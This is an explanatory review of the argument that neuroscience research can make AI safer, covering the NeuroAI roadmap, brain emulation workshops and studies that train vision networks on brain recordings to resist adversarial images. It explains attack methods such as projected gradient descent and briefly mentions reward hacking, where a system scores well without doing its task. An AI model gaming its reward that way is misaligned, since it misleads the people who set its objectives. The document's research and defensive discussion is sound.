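# The case that neuroscience research advances AI safety

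## What is being proposed, and what would have to be true for it to work?

NeuroAI is research that joins neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Some researchers use ideas from the brain to build or understand AI systems, and others use AI to study brains. AI safety is the field concerned with making AI systems helpful and keeping them from doing harm. Between 2023 and 2025, a fairly small group of neuroscientists, safety researchers and funders argued that brain research could make AI safer and deserved funding for that reason. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of more than a hundred pages, gives the fullest statement of this argument. The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder of neuroscience and longevity research, issued it in November 2024, and a revised version followed in April 2025.

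Mineault and colleagues observe that people are the only generally intelligent agents we know of, and that people also behave fairly safely. People cope with situations unlike any they have met, usually explore without serious harm, work out what a speaker means, and cooperate. The researchers attribute these abilities to the brain's architecture and the way it learns. If they are right, engineers could study the brain to make AI safer, as earlier engineers studied it to make AI more capable.

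Neuroscience has long helped improve AI's performance. Mineault's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, written for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, credits it with inspiring artificial neurons, reinforcement learning, and the image-recognition networks that mimic the stages of the visual system. Most of the field still focuses on performance. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), from a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, builds its research agenda around gaps in what AI can do: it deals poorly with the physical world, learns in ways that leave it brittle, and uses too much energy and data. Brittleness is also a safety problem, but the agenda as a whole is about capability. So people who make the safety case are asking a field with other aims to put some of its effort into safety.

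### Networks, objectives and representations

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes on the output. A network with random weights computes nothing useful. To train it, engineers choose a training objective, or loss function, which produces a number measuring how badly the network did on an example, such as how little probability it gave to "dog" for a photograph of a dog. A procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this number, and repeats this over a great many examples. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, and the number is a reward that training increases.

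Engineers know a network's training objective exactly, but they don't write its final weights by hand, so they may have little idea what the network learned in order to meet that objective. A good part of AI safety is about this gap in their knowledge.

When a trained network receives a picture, each of its units takes on a value, and the list of these values is the network's representation of the picture. Brains have representations in the same sense. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats the activity of a brain region as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A picture of a dog produces one point and a picture of a wolf produces another. The distances between such points show which differences the region registers. These distances matter for how a system generalises, because later stages of processing can easily treat two things alike when their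 points are close together.

### How to compare a brain with a network

It is hard to compare a brain directly with a neural network because brain scans measure activity in voxels (small cubes of tissue), networks are made of units, and there is no known mapping between the two. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced a method of the same name that doesn't need such a mapping. Researchers show both systems the same set of pictures. Within each system, they compute how different the responses are for every pair of pictures, and then they correlate the two sets of differences.

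Three pictures are enough to see it work. The numbers below are invented distances for a person and two models.

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| dog and bus | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| wolf and bus | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The person's distances average 6, so their deviations from that average are −5, 2 and 3. Model A's distances average 5, and their deviations are −3, 1 and 2. Multiplying these deviations pair by pair and adding the products gives 15 + 2 + 6 = 23. The squared deviations sum to 38 for the person and 14 for Model A, so the correlation is 23 / √(38 × 14), or about 0.997. Model B's deviations are 1, −3 and 2, so the products sum to −5 and the correlation is about −0.22.

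Model A's distances all differ from the person's, but their pattern is almost identical. Model B places the dog much nearer to the bus than to the wolf, as a network might if it relied on the street in the background of both pictures. It could still label all three pictures correctly, but it would have trouble with a dog on a beach.

The result is sensitive to the choice of statistic. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that researchers often use rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. On that measure Model A scores 1 and Model B scores 0.5, because Model B, like the person, places wolf and bus furthest apart. Three pairs are too few for either score to mean much, and real studies use far more. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* compares a vision model with human brain scans, and one of its tests uses 50 natural images, which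 make 1,225 pairs.

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) defines representational alignment as a measure of agreement between the representations of two learning agents, one of them typically a human. In AI safety, by contrast, "alignment" usually means that a system's behaviour fits human values, intentions and goals. Whether agreement in representations leads to good behaviour is an empirical question that *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) lists among the field's open problems.

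### Robustness, specification and assurance

Mineault and colleagues use a division from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to sort the kinds of safety problem that neuroscience might help with. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini set it out in the first post of DeepMind's safety research blog. Vika (2018) announced the blog on 27 September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

Robustness means behaving well, or failing harmlessly, on unexpected or hostile inputs. In The Transmitter, Mineault gives the example of an image-recognition model that correctly labels a photograph of a pet chihuahua, but confidently labels it a microwave after someone adds a little carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Robustness also includes a system handling situations that are unusual but not hostile, such as a self-driving car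 encountering a broken traffic light in a snowstorm, and detecting when its own output is uncertain.

Specification means getting a system to pursue what its designers intend, including their values. The usual example of failure is an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible, which does so at the expense of human health and safety. A more everyday failure is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task.

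Assurance means being able to check that a system works as intended. It includes interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a network, and monitoring systems in use for unusual behaviour.

Robustness and specification problems can look alike from outside, since in both cases the system does something its designers did not want. One can tell them apart by imagining two scores, the reward the system trains on and a hidden score for what the designers care about. If the two scores differ, the problem is specification. If they are the same and the system still fails when conditions change, the problem is robustness.

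Some of the roadmap's proposals fit none of these, because they aim to copy a whole mind, including whatever makes it safe. Mineault and colleagues label these proposals separately, as simulation.

Many AI risks fall outside the proposal. A robust, well-specified system that anyone can check will do what its owner intends, even if the owner intends harm. Mineault and colleagues mention misuse and races between companies as risks, but they focus on technical safety, mainly for future systems that act on their own rather than today's chatbots.

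### At what level should one study the brain?

Anyone who wants to borrow from the brain has to decide how closely to look at it. The usual terms for this come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, such as putting items in order. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, such as repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item. The implementation level describes what physically carries out the procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives three options for sorting: Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, or a person sorting index cards by hand.

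The scheme fits AI a little less neatly. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) recounts an earlier analysis of Deep Q-Networks, a kind of reinforcement learning system. In that analysis, the computational level is the task of choosing actions that earn the most reward, the algorithmic level is the learning algorithm, and the implementation level is the set of software choices. These levels describe how engineers train the network, but not what the trained network does internally. Researchers can say only trivial things about its internal workings until someone interprets them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in neural networks.

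The levels matter to the safety case mainly because each proposal relies on one or two of them. Simulating a brain down to its cells may capture the features that matter without anyone knowing which they are, but Mineault and colleagues expect it to take many years and waste a great deal of computing power. Copying only the brain's goals or its algorithms would take fewer resources but may leave out the detail that made the brain robust. The roadmap recommends working at all the levels together. That is a reasonable hedge, but by itself it leaves open where a funder with a limited budget should start.

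### Who made the case

The earliest of the main contributors is Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. In early 2022 he began publishing a series of posts on "brain-like AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with the full range of human abilities. The series ran to 15 parts (*“Intro to brain-like-AGI safety” series just finished*). Byrnes asks what to do if somebody builds an AGI on the brain's principles. *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* restates his main argument, that the programmers of such a system would have to write its reward function, that the wrong choice would produce something callously indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody yet knows the right one. Byrnes looks for clues in the brain's innate drives. In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues treat the brain as a model of safety, whereas Byrnes treats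 brain-like AI as dangerous unless somebody solves the reward function problem first.

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Byrnes (2023) concluded that speeding up connectomics, the mapping of which neurons connect to which, would make the arrival of superhuman AI go better. A second post that year was more pessimistic about uploading, or running a particular person's brain on a computer, unless researchers first understand how the brain works.

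Uploading, or whole brain emulation, was also the subject of a meeting in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023, to which the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that backs early-stage technology, invited thirty researchers. According to the institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the hope was to have human-like software minds before unaligned AGI arrives. The executive summary lists three conditions the strategy depends on: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up a good deal, and rushing must not create other risks or ethical problems. Participants voted for the best project ideas, and the top three received small prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

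A year later, on 21 and 22 May 2024, about sixty people met in Berkeley for a broader successor. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes four routes that they compared:

- high-fidelity emulation, a digital human brain built from detailed biological models
- low-fidelity emulation, which makes do with partial data, animal models and machine learning
- brain-computer interfaces, which would help people work with AI
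- "prosocial" approaches, which would build particular human traits and values into AI

Several of the roadmap's authors attended the 2024 meeting. Niccolò Zanichelli had also attended in 2023, while Patrick Mineault, Joanne Peng and Andrew Payne were new. Mineault argued for the low-fidelity route, saying that neuroscientists could do much of their work faster on virtual brains than on animals.

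The roadmap followed in November. Its three lead authors, Mineault, Zanichelli and Peng, list the Amaranth Foundation as an affiliation. The revised version has twelve other authors, from universities, research institutes and the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio. They wrote for neuroscientists who might work on safety and for safety funders who might pay for neuroscience. Some of the authors would plausibly benefit if those funders agreed, which is common in roadmaps but is a reason to look harder at the evidence than at the recommendations.

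For each proposal, they explain the idea, ask which safety problem it would reduce and what data and tools it would need, and recommend what to do next. When considering the safety problem, they prefer ideas that help safety without drastically increasing capability. They define neuroscience broadly, from studies using electrodes in animals to purely behavioural studies of people.

Mineault and colleagues go beyond a literature review in parts of their work. To estimate how fast neural recording is improving, for instance, they ran a language model over 44,000 abstracts and found 513 promising papers. They then checked the extracted figures by hand and merged them with older databases, ending up with 151 usable papers. They had less to analyse elsewhere, and say that many of the proposals were embryonic and scattered across white papers, blog posts and short talks.

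Mineault also took the argument to other audiences, in a Devcon talk in Bangkok that same November and, after the preprint, in the Transmitter article. The talk's abstract, *NeuroAI for AI safety*, presents NeuroAI as a way towards technologies that favour defence over attack. Marblestone and Payne, who co-wrote the roadmap, have since argued for a narrower version. Their *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* calls for a map of the deep-brain structures behind reward, self-control and sociality, which is close to Byrnes's programme. Marblestone had already explained Byrnes's theory to general readers in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

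### The eight proposals

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Train networks to predict how real neurons respond to any stimulus ("sensory digital twins"), find out what makes them robust, and build that into AI | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Simulate an animal's brain and body from recordings of its activity and behaviour | Simulation |
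| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from the wiring up, using connectomes and recorded activity | Simulation |
| Better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing probabilistic models of how people think | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Use recorded brain responses as an extra target when training AI | Specification, robustness |
| An evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages that retrace natural evolution | Specification |
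| Inferring the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain's learning optimises and what it counts as reward | Specification |
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Turn the tools of brain research on artificial networks | Assurance |

The paper's first public summary listed seven proposals and fourteen authors. It omitted one proposal, the evolutionary curriculum, and one author, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

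These proposals are very different. A university laboratory can fine-tune a vision model on existing recordings this year, while a detailed simulation of a human brain would need instruments that do not exist. Evidence for one therefore has little bearing on another, and the claim that "neuroscience helps AI safety" is too broad to be simply true or false.

### What would have to be true

Most versions of the case do share a skeleton, though. It runs as follows.

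1. People have properties that we want AI systems to have.
2. Mechanisms in the brain produce those properties.
3. Researchers can find the mechanisms and transfer them to machines.
4. They can do so in time to affect the AI systems that matter.
5. The work adds more to safety than to capabilities.
6. The same money would not do more good elsewhere.

It is easy to accept that people have properties worth copying in perception, since they don't mistake the chihuahua for a microwave, but harder to accept this for values, given how badly people can treat one another. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose to copy selectively.

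The inference from good behaviour to brain mechanisms deserves more suspicion than it tends to get. The roadmap states that people form societies that encourage helpful conduct and discourage harm, and that the capacity for this comes "in part" from the brain's architecture, which leaves open how large that part is. People also behave well because they grow up among other people, because there are laws, and because no single person is powerful enough to ignore everybody else. A machine with a brain's mechanisms but none of those surroundings might not behave like a decent person.

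Transferring a mechanism to AI is a separate task from finding it, and for the properties in question researchers are mostly still trying to find the mechanisms. Mineault concedes in The Transmitter that many of the aspects of cognition most relevant to safety remain poorly characterised, including why people resist adversarial examples and how they simulate other minds to cooperate. The roadmap sets a seven-year horizon for its large coordinated projects, which runs to late 2031 when counted from publication.

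Whether safety gains outrun capability gains is the most openly disputed of the six. The 2023 workshop report records a worry that the neuroscience behind emulation might speed up AGI without helping safety, and notes that there was no consensus. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the full case for this worry, but allows that some of the research, connectomics in particular, may do more good than harm. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes likewise distinguishes the parts of the brain that researchers should understand soon from those they should leave until later. So much of this dispute may be about which neuroscience to do.

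How neuroscience compares with other uses of the money depends on the funder's goals. Mineault and colleagues point out that better tools and data would also speed up brain research and medical technology. A foundation that cares about those benefits can count them, but one that gives only to reduce risk from AI has to compare neuroscience with the other safety research it could fund.

Not every proposal depends on all of these conditions. Using a neuroscientist's methods to look inside a language model does not depend on people being good, because it borrows only the methods. Whole brain emulation does not require finding the mechanisms, but the copy must be accurate in every respect that matters. Byrnes's programme also requires that future AGI resemble the brain closely enough to have a reward function of the relevant kind.

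A proposal that needs all six claims to be true can be unlikely to work even if each claim is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true given that the ones above it are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 percent. Funding the proposal could still make sense, because a 12 percent chance of making powerful AI safer could be worth a lot. But some failures are worse than others. If the mechanisms can't be transferred or arrive too late, funders will have wasted some money and probably learned something about brains, whereas work that adds more to capabilities than to safety would make the problem worse.

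## Does training on brain data make machine vision harder to fool?

The most direct tests of the case for neuroscience have been in vision. Several laboratories have recorded from animals' visual systems, used the recordings to train image-recognition networks, and then tried to fool those networks. If the networks are harder to fool than ordinary ones, that is some evidence that researchers can transfer a desirable property from a brain to a machine.

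### Attacks and the standard defence

An adversarial attack is roughly training in reverse. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cuts the total change back to a preset limit if it goes over, and repeats.

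The limit, written ε, applies to a measure of the change's size. The L∞ measure is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 limit allows a large change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale is an L∞ change of about 0.004, which nobody would see.

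PGD requires access to the network's weights, but a decision-based boundary attack needs only the model's answers. The attacker uses those answers to search for a picture as close as possible to the original that the model still mislabels. Mineault and colleagues point out that researchers have also found similar weaknesses in large language models and in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person.

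One explanation of why networks are so easy to fool is that they rely on non-robust features. These predict the right label on ordinary pictures, as robust features do, but a slight change to the pixels can reverse them. A faint regularity in a dog's fur might be non-robust, while the shape of its ears might still predict the label after the picture changes a little. Networks come to rely on non-robust features because training rewards anything that predicts the label, and far more non-robust features are available. On this account, evolution selected animals whose visual systems rely on robust features.

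Adversarial training is the standard defence. Before each update, the engineer attacks the training pictures, and then trains the network to give the attacked versions their correct labels. Formally, the engineer looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all pictures x with labels y, of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

where f is the network and δ is the change to the picture. In other words, the network has to do well on the worst picture within the limit.

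Adversarial training works, but it takes a lot of computing power because every training step includes a whole attack. As of early 2025, according to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (two standard sets of very small photographs) had taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and they still did worse than people. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, human-level robustness was projected to take several orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) also note in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* that networks defended against L∞ attacks often do badly when the attacker measures the change in another way.

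### How a sensory digital twin works

The roadmap's main tool here is the sensory digital twin, a network that learns to imitate real neurons. Most existing ones model the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Building one goes like this:

1. Researchers show an animal thousands of pictures and record how strongly each neuron responds to each picture.
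2. They feed the same pictures to a network. Its first part, the core, turns a picture into a list of features. All the neurons share one core.
3. Each neuron has its own readout, a set of weights that combines the core's features into a predicted firing rate. The model may also take in the animal's pupil size, eye position or running speed, which affect the neurons too.
4. Training compares the predicted firing with the recorded firing, and adjusts the core and all the readouts together.

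Researchers can then test the twin on millions of pictures that no animal ever saw. They can also inspect every unit inside it, which they can't do in an animal.

The core is the valuable part because it should capture how the whole area responds, rather than how one neuron does. Cores appear to transfer between animals. Mineault and colleagues describe a core trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. A model using this core and 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse made predictions as good as those of a model trained only on 76 minutes of recording from that mouse.

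### How much recording a twin needs

A neuron's response varies even when the animal sees the same picture twice, and no model of the picture can predict that part. Researchers therefore score twins by the fraction of explainable variance they explain, where 1 means the model predicts everything that depends on the stimulus. Mineault and colleagues collected this score from ten studies and found that it follows a simple law:

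explained variance = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, a and c are constants fitted to the data, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which climbs from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. Extending the curves gives an estimate of the recording time needed to explain 80 percent of the variance. For V1 the estimate is 3 hours in macaques and 8 in mice, but for macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway, it is 26 hours. A single session with current electrodes lasts at most three or four hours, which is about enough for macaque V1, but V4 would take recordings over several days.

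These are best-case figures because the studies tested their models on pictures much like the ones in training, while the project is about pictures unlike them. The projections also concern the fit to individual neurons, which depends largely on the readout, but the core limits how good that fit can get. If a core captures only 70 percent of what an area computes, no amount of recording from one more neuron will raise its predictions above 70 percent.

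Mineault and colleagues estimated separate slopes for readouts and cores, using data on mouse V1 that Konstantin Lurz and colleagues published in 2021. The slope a was 1.13 for readouts and 0.15 for cores, a moderate difference that implies a much larger difference in the amount of data needed.

Suppose a score rises from 80 to 95 percent. Inverting the sigmoid turns each score p into ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. The odds go from 4 to 19, a factor of 4.75. Under the law, the data must then grow by a factor of 4.75^(1/a):

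| Part of the twin | Slope a | Extra data to go from 80 to 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | 1.13 | about 4 times |
| Core | 0.15 | about 32,000 times |

This assumes natural logarithms. The roadmap writes only "log", but its appendix includes a derivation that requires natural logarithms. For an idealised linear neuron with M readout weights, N observations and noise variance s², the appendix derives an explained variance of N/(N + Ms²) and rewrites it as σ(log N − log M − log s²). The two expressions are equal only if the logarithms are natural. The slope in this ideal case is exactly 1, close to the fitted 1.13. With base-10 logarithms, the factors would be about 24 and 24 billion.

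The figure of 32,000 is an illustration, too uncertain to plan a budget around. Rounding the slope to 0.15 is enough to allow anything from about 23,000 to 46,000, and the estimate comes from one dataset and one kind of model. The data for a core are also measured differently, as recording time multiplied by the number of neurons, so a laboratory can get more by recording from more neurons at once or by pooling animals. A better-designed core might learn faster too. Still, a good model of one neuron takes much less data than a good model of what its brain area does, and the model of the area is the one that might explain robustness.

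### Four attempts to use brain data

The roadmap reviews four studies that added brain data to ordinary image-recognition training, a method it calls neural data augmentation. As far as Mineault and colleagues knew, nobody had trained a network purely to imitate neurons at scale and then attacked it.

Li and colleagues used mice, because genetic tools allow recordings from about 8,000 of their neurons at once. The mice stood on a treadmill with their heads fixed and watched 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. From the responses, the researchers built a digital twin, used it to predict cleaned-up responses, and calculated how similar the responses were for every pair among 5,000 of the pictures. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, to label other photographs, with a second term in its loss:

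L = L_task + α L_similarity

The second term grows as the network's similarity for a pair of pictures differs more from the mouse's, and α sets the term's weight. The network was thus trained to label pictures correctly and to treat pictures as similar when the mouse brain did.

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Activity in IT predicts very accurately what a monkey will take an object to be. The researchers recorded from IT in six macaques and fine-tuned a network so that its late layers represented pictures more like IT does. The models whose representations were closest to IT's also made mistakes more like people's.

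An earlier study, *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, used no brain recordings during training. The researchers put a fixed model of macaque V1, including the randomness of real neurons, in front of an ordinary network and trained that network as usual. They called the resulting models VOneNets.

In the fourth study, *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained one network to label pictures and, at the same time, to predict the responses of 458 neurons in the V1 of two macaques. The two tasks shared the network's early layers, so features that helped predict the neurons' responses could also be used for labelling. The researchers trained the network only on clean pictures, then tested it on pictures with 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and fog.

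The gains below are those the roadmap lists, in each case over the same network without brain data.

| Source of brain data | Network | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | Random noise, CIFAR-10 | 22.5 points |
| Mouse V1 (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-34 | Random noise, CIFAR-100 | 12.9 points |
| Macaque IT (Dapello and colleagues) | CORnet-S | L∞ attack, ε = 0.001, familiar type of image | 20.9 points |
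| Macaque IT (Dapello and colleagues) | CORnet-S | L∞ attack, ε = 0.002, new type of image | 11.1 points |
| Model of macaque V1 (VOneNets) | ResNet-50 | Strong PGD attack, ImageNet | 37.1 points |
| Model of macaque V1 (VOneNets) | AlexNet | Strong PGD attack, ImageNet | 18.1 points |
| Macaque V1 (Safarani and colleagues) | VGG-19 | 14 distortions, small ImageNet pictures | 9.0 percent |

Every row shows an improvement, and the studies cover two species, two brain areas and several networks. But the rows measure different things, so the record is less impressive than it first looks.

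A network can handle random noise, blur or fog well and still fail when somebody searches for the worst possible change to a picture, so the rows for mouse V1 and for the 14 distortions are weak evidence of whether a network is hard to fool. Safarani and colleagues found improvements on 9 of the 14 distortions and none for the weather group. Their summary score is the accuracy of the network trained on brain data divided by the ordinary network's, so the roadmap's 9.0 percent may well be a relative gain. A 9 percent relative gain on an accuracy of 30 percent is only 2.7 percentage points.

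The attacks on the IT-trained network were real but very weak. Their L∞ limit was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, Mineault and colleagues used a limit of 8/255, about thirty times as large. Dapello and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to images with different statistics but not to kinds of object missing from the brain data. That is a serious restriction for a safety method, because protection matters most for unfamiliar objects, such as an unusual obstacle in the road.

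### How much of the gain comes from the brain?

Adding any second objective to training can make a network less brittle, so the studies need controls. Li and colleagues trained a network on a shuffled version of their similarity table, in which the values no longer belonged to the right pairs of pictures. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they then measured the smallest change that fooled each network. The median L∞ change was 0.0025 for the ordinary network, 0.0030 with the shuffled table and 0.0034 with the real one. More than half of the improvement therefore came from a table with no information about which pictures a mouse treats as alike. The rest seems to come from the mouse data, and it held up against further attacks under most ways of measuring the change. Safarani and colleagues ran a similar control on their distorted pictures, and the shuffled data gave no benefit.

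*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) raises a different doubt about the mouse result. It found a correlation of 0.83 between the similarities between pictures in the mouse data and those computed by comparing the pictures pixel by pixel. Networks trained on pixel similarity became somewhat more robust to random noise and to a boundary attack, without any mouse data. They gained nothing against attacks made on one network and transferred to another, so pixel similarity isn't a full substitute. But much of what the network learned from the mouse may be that pictures with similar layouts of light and dark are similar.

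*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) presents a comparable challenge to the V1 front end. The study put the VOneNet front end on a small three-layer network and found its robustness "only slight, though genuine and non-zero", and far below that of adversarial training. Replacing the model of V1 with a wavelet transform, a standard mathematical way of breaking a picture into patterns of different sizes and orientations, and adding plain random noise worked much better than the biological version. In both designs the randomness seemed indispensable, and none of the front end's components gave meaningful robustness by itself.

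Other work offers more support for copying biology. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the front end helps only when its responses resemble those of V1. The gains can add up when researchers copy more of the visual system. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) added a model of the retina and the stages before the cortex. On distorted pictures, a ResNet-18 gained 10.3 percent in relative accuracy from the V1 model, 12.7 percent from the retina model and 18.1 percent from both, but lost about 4 percent of its accuracy on clean pictures. Both studies used common distortions, so brain-inspired designs seem to help more reliably with bad weather and poor cameras than with an adversary.

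### Comparison with a defended network

All the gains in the table are measured against a network with no defence. A strong attack can push such a network's accuracy to around zero, so almost any method looks good by comparison. For somebody who wants a secure vision system, the alternative to brain data is adversarial training, which did much better. Brain data raised the median change needed to fool the network of Li and colleagues by about a third, from 0.0025 to 0.0034, which is still less than a single brightness step. For the best adversarially trained network of the time, the figure was 0.029, more than eight times that of the brain-trained network.

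Li and colleagues reply that they didn't design their method to resist attacks, and that it doesn't specialise in one measure of change as adversarial training does. That is a fair point, and it fits the only favourable comparison with defended networks in these studies. The DiCarlo Lab, which built the VOneNets, reports that these networks beat the best methods of the time by 3 percent on a benchmark that combines attacks with common distortions. A method that helps a little with every kind of change can score highest on such a benchmark even if other methods resist attacks better.

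Mineault and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the baselines and ran simulations to see how well the method could work under ideal conditions. They used an adversarially trained "teacher" network as a stand-in for the brain because they could record it perfectly. A "student" network then learned from it in one of several ways. The task was a toy version of recognising handwritten digits, in which each digit is a row of 40 numbers. With the smallest training set, 5,000 examples, the students' accuracy under attack was as follows.

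| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| From the teacher's labels only | 45% |
| From the labels and the teacher's internal representations | 62% |
| By adversarial training | 68% |

Combining matched representations with adversarial training added at most 1 point to adversarial training alone.

The student that scored 62 percent never saw an attacked picture, yet it closed about three quarters of the gap to adversarial training. It learned something about how the teacher told digits apart that carried over to attacks, so the idea behind neural data augmentation is sound. Even the extra point may be worth having, since Mineault and colleagues estimate that gaining it otherwise would take about twice the computing power.

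But the simulated conditions are much better than any laboratory's. The student was trained on noiseless activity from every unit in three layers of its teacher, for as many examples as the researchers wanted to generate. When they moved to CIFAR-10 and added noise of 5 or 10 percent to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and finally disappeared. Real recordings are far noisier than that. Li and colleagues had the same problem with their mice, and did not see the same boost when they trained a network on the raw recordings instead of the twin's predictions.

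Digital twins can therefore be used to remove noise from the brain data before a network is trained on it. But a twin with a mediocre core replaces random errors with systematic ones, and the network will learn those too. The core is also the part of the twin that improves slowly with more data.

### Are the neurons themselves robust?

All of this assumes that the brain's representations are robust, which seems obvious given how people see. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* by running adversarial attacks on a monkey's neurons.

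An attacker can't read the weights of a brain, so Guo and colleagues built a model of 21 recording sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, starting from an adversarially trained network. Each day for six days, they attacked the model, showed the resulting pictures to the monkey, and used the neurons' responses to improve the model for the next day. On the sixth day, the smallest image changes they used altered the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as on the second day.

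For each site, they took the largest shift in response that a change of a given size could produce and divided it by how much the site's response normally varies from picture to picture. They did the same for units in artificial networks. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the common belief, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the sites and those two networks is probably wider, because the attacks on the networks used their exact weights, while the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model.

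IT neurons responded differently to a picture after an L2 change of only 1, less than the 1.73 it takes to turn one pixel from black to white. At that size of change, people asked whether two pictures were identical were right 51 percent of the time, about chance. With changes of around 2.5 to 4, Guo and colleagues could make pictures that normally drew little response from a site drive it as strongly as its preferred pictures did. At 10, the changed pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the preferred pictures.

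If that is right, copying the responses of single IT neurons would make a model no more robust than adversarial training does, since adversarial training already produces units at least as steady as those neurons. Guo and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile this with how well primates see. Either primate vision is less robust than people think, or the brain corrects the errors, perhaps across the whole population of IT neurons or in an area that receives their output.

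Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, deny that there is a paradox. A system can be robust when its individual units are not, and vice versa, because robustness depends on how later stages combine the units. They assume that the altered pictures didn't fool the monkey, and conclude that IT does not represent an object's category in a few dedicated neurons. This seems the more natural reading, though the experiment did not test what the monkey took the pictures to be. It is only partly encouraging for neural data augmentation, because the robustness would then lie in the joint activity of a very large number of neurons, and a recording from a couple of hundred might miss most of it. Lonnqvist and colleagues also make this point and call for much larger recordings.

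Studies conflict on the reverse question of whether networks that engineers have made robust end up resembling brains. When Guo and colleagues looked for the best starting model of IT, an adversarially trained network scored best on all three of their criteria. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine robust ImageNet models by measuring whether two systems lean the same way when sorting the same pictures. The robust models differed from ordinary ones but were no closer to macaque V4 and IT. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues a related point about people. There may be several ways to make a network robust, and engineers may not find the brain's way first.

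### Can pictures fool people too?

The first explanation, that primate vision is less robust than it seems, has some support. Researchers have made altered pictures that mislead people who see them only briefly, and others that mislead monkeys. But as Guo and colleagues point out, those changes were large and plainly visible, with L2 sizes between about 21 and 49. Above about 20, an attacker can fool anybody by pasting a different object into the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that much smaller changes also affect people. Changes of as little as 2 steps on the 256-level brightness scale, enough to fool ordinary networks, biased people's forced choices reliably above chance, though this is a much weaker effect than a confident wrong label.

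Stronger attacks on people may exist. The attacks that break networks use exact knowledge of the network, and nobody has that knowledge of a human brain. Before Guo and colleagues built their model, they and most of the field thought IT neurons were unlikely to react to small changes to a picture, because experimenters had tried only large or random changes. They propose running the same daily loop on behaviour, with people or monkeys labelling the pictures and a model learning which changes mislead them.

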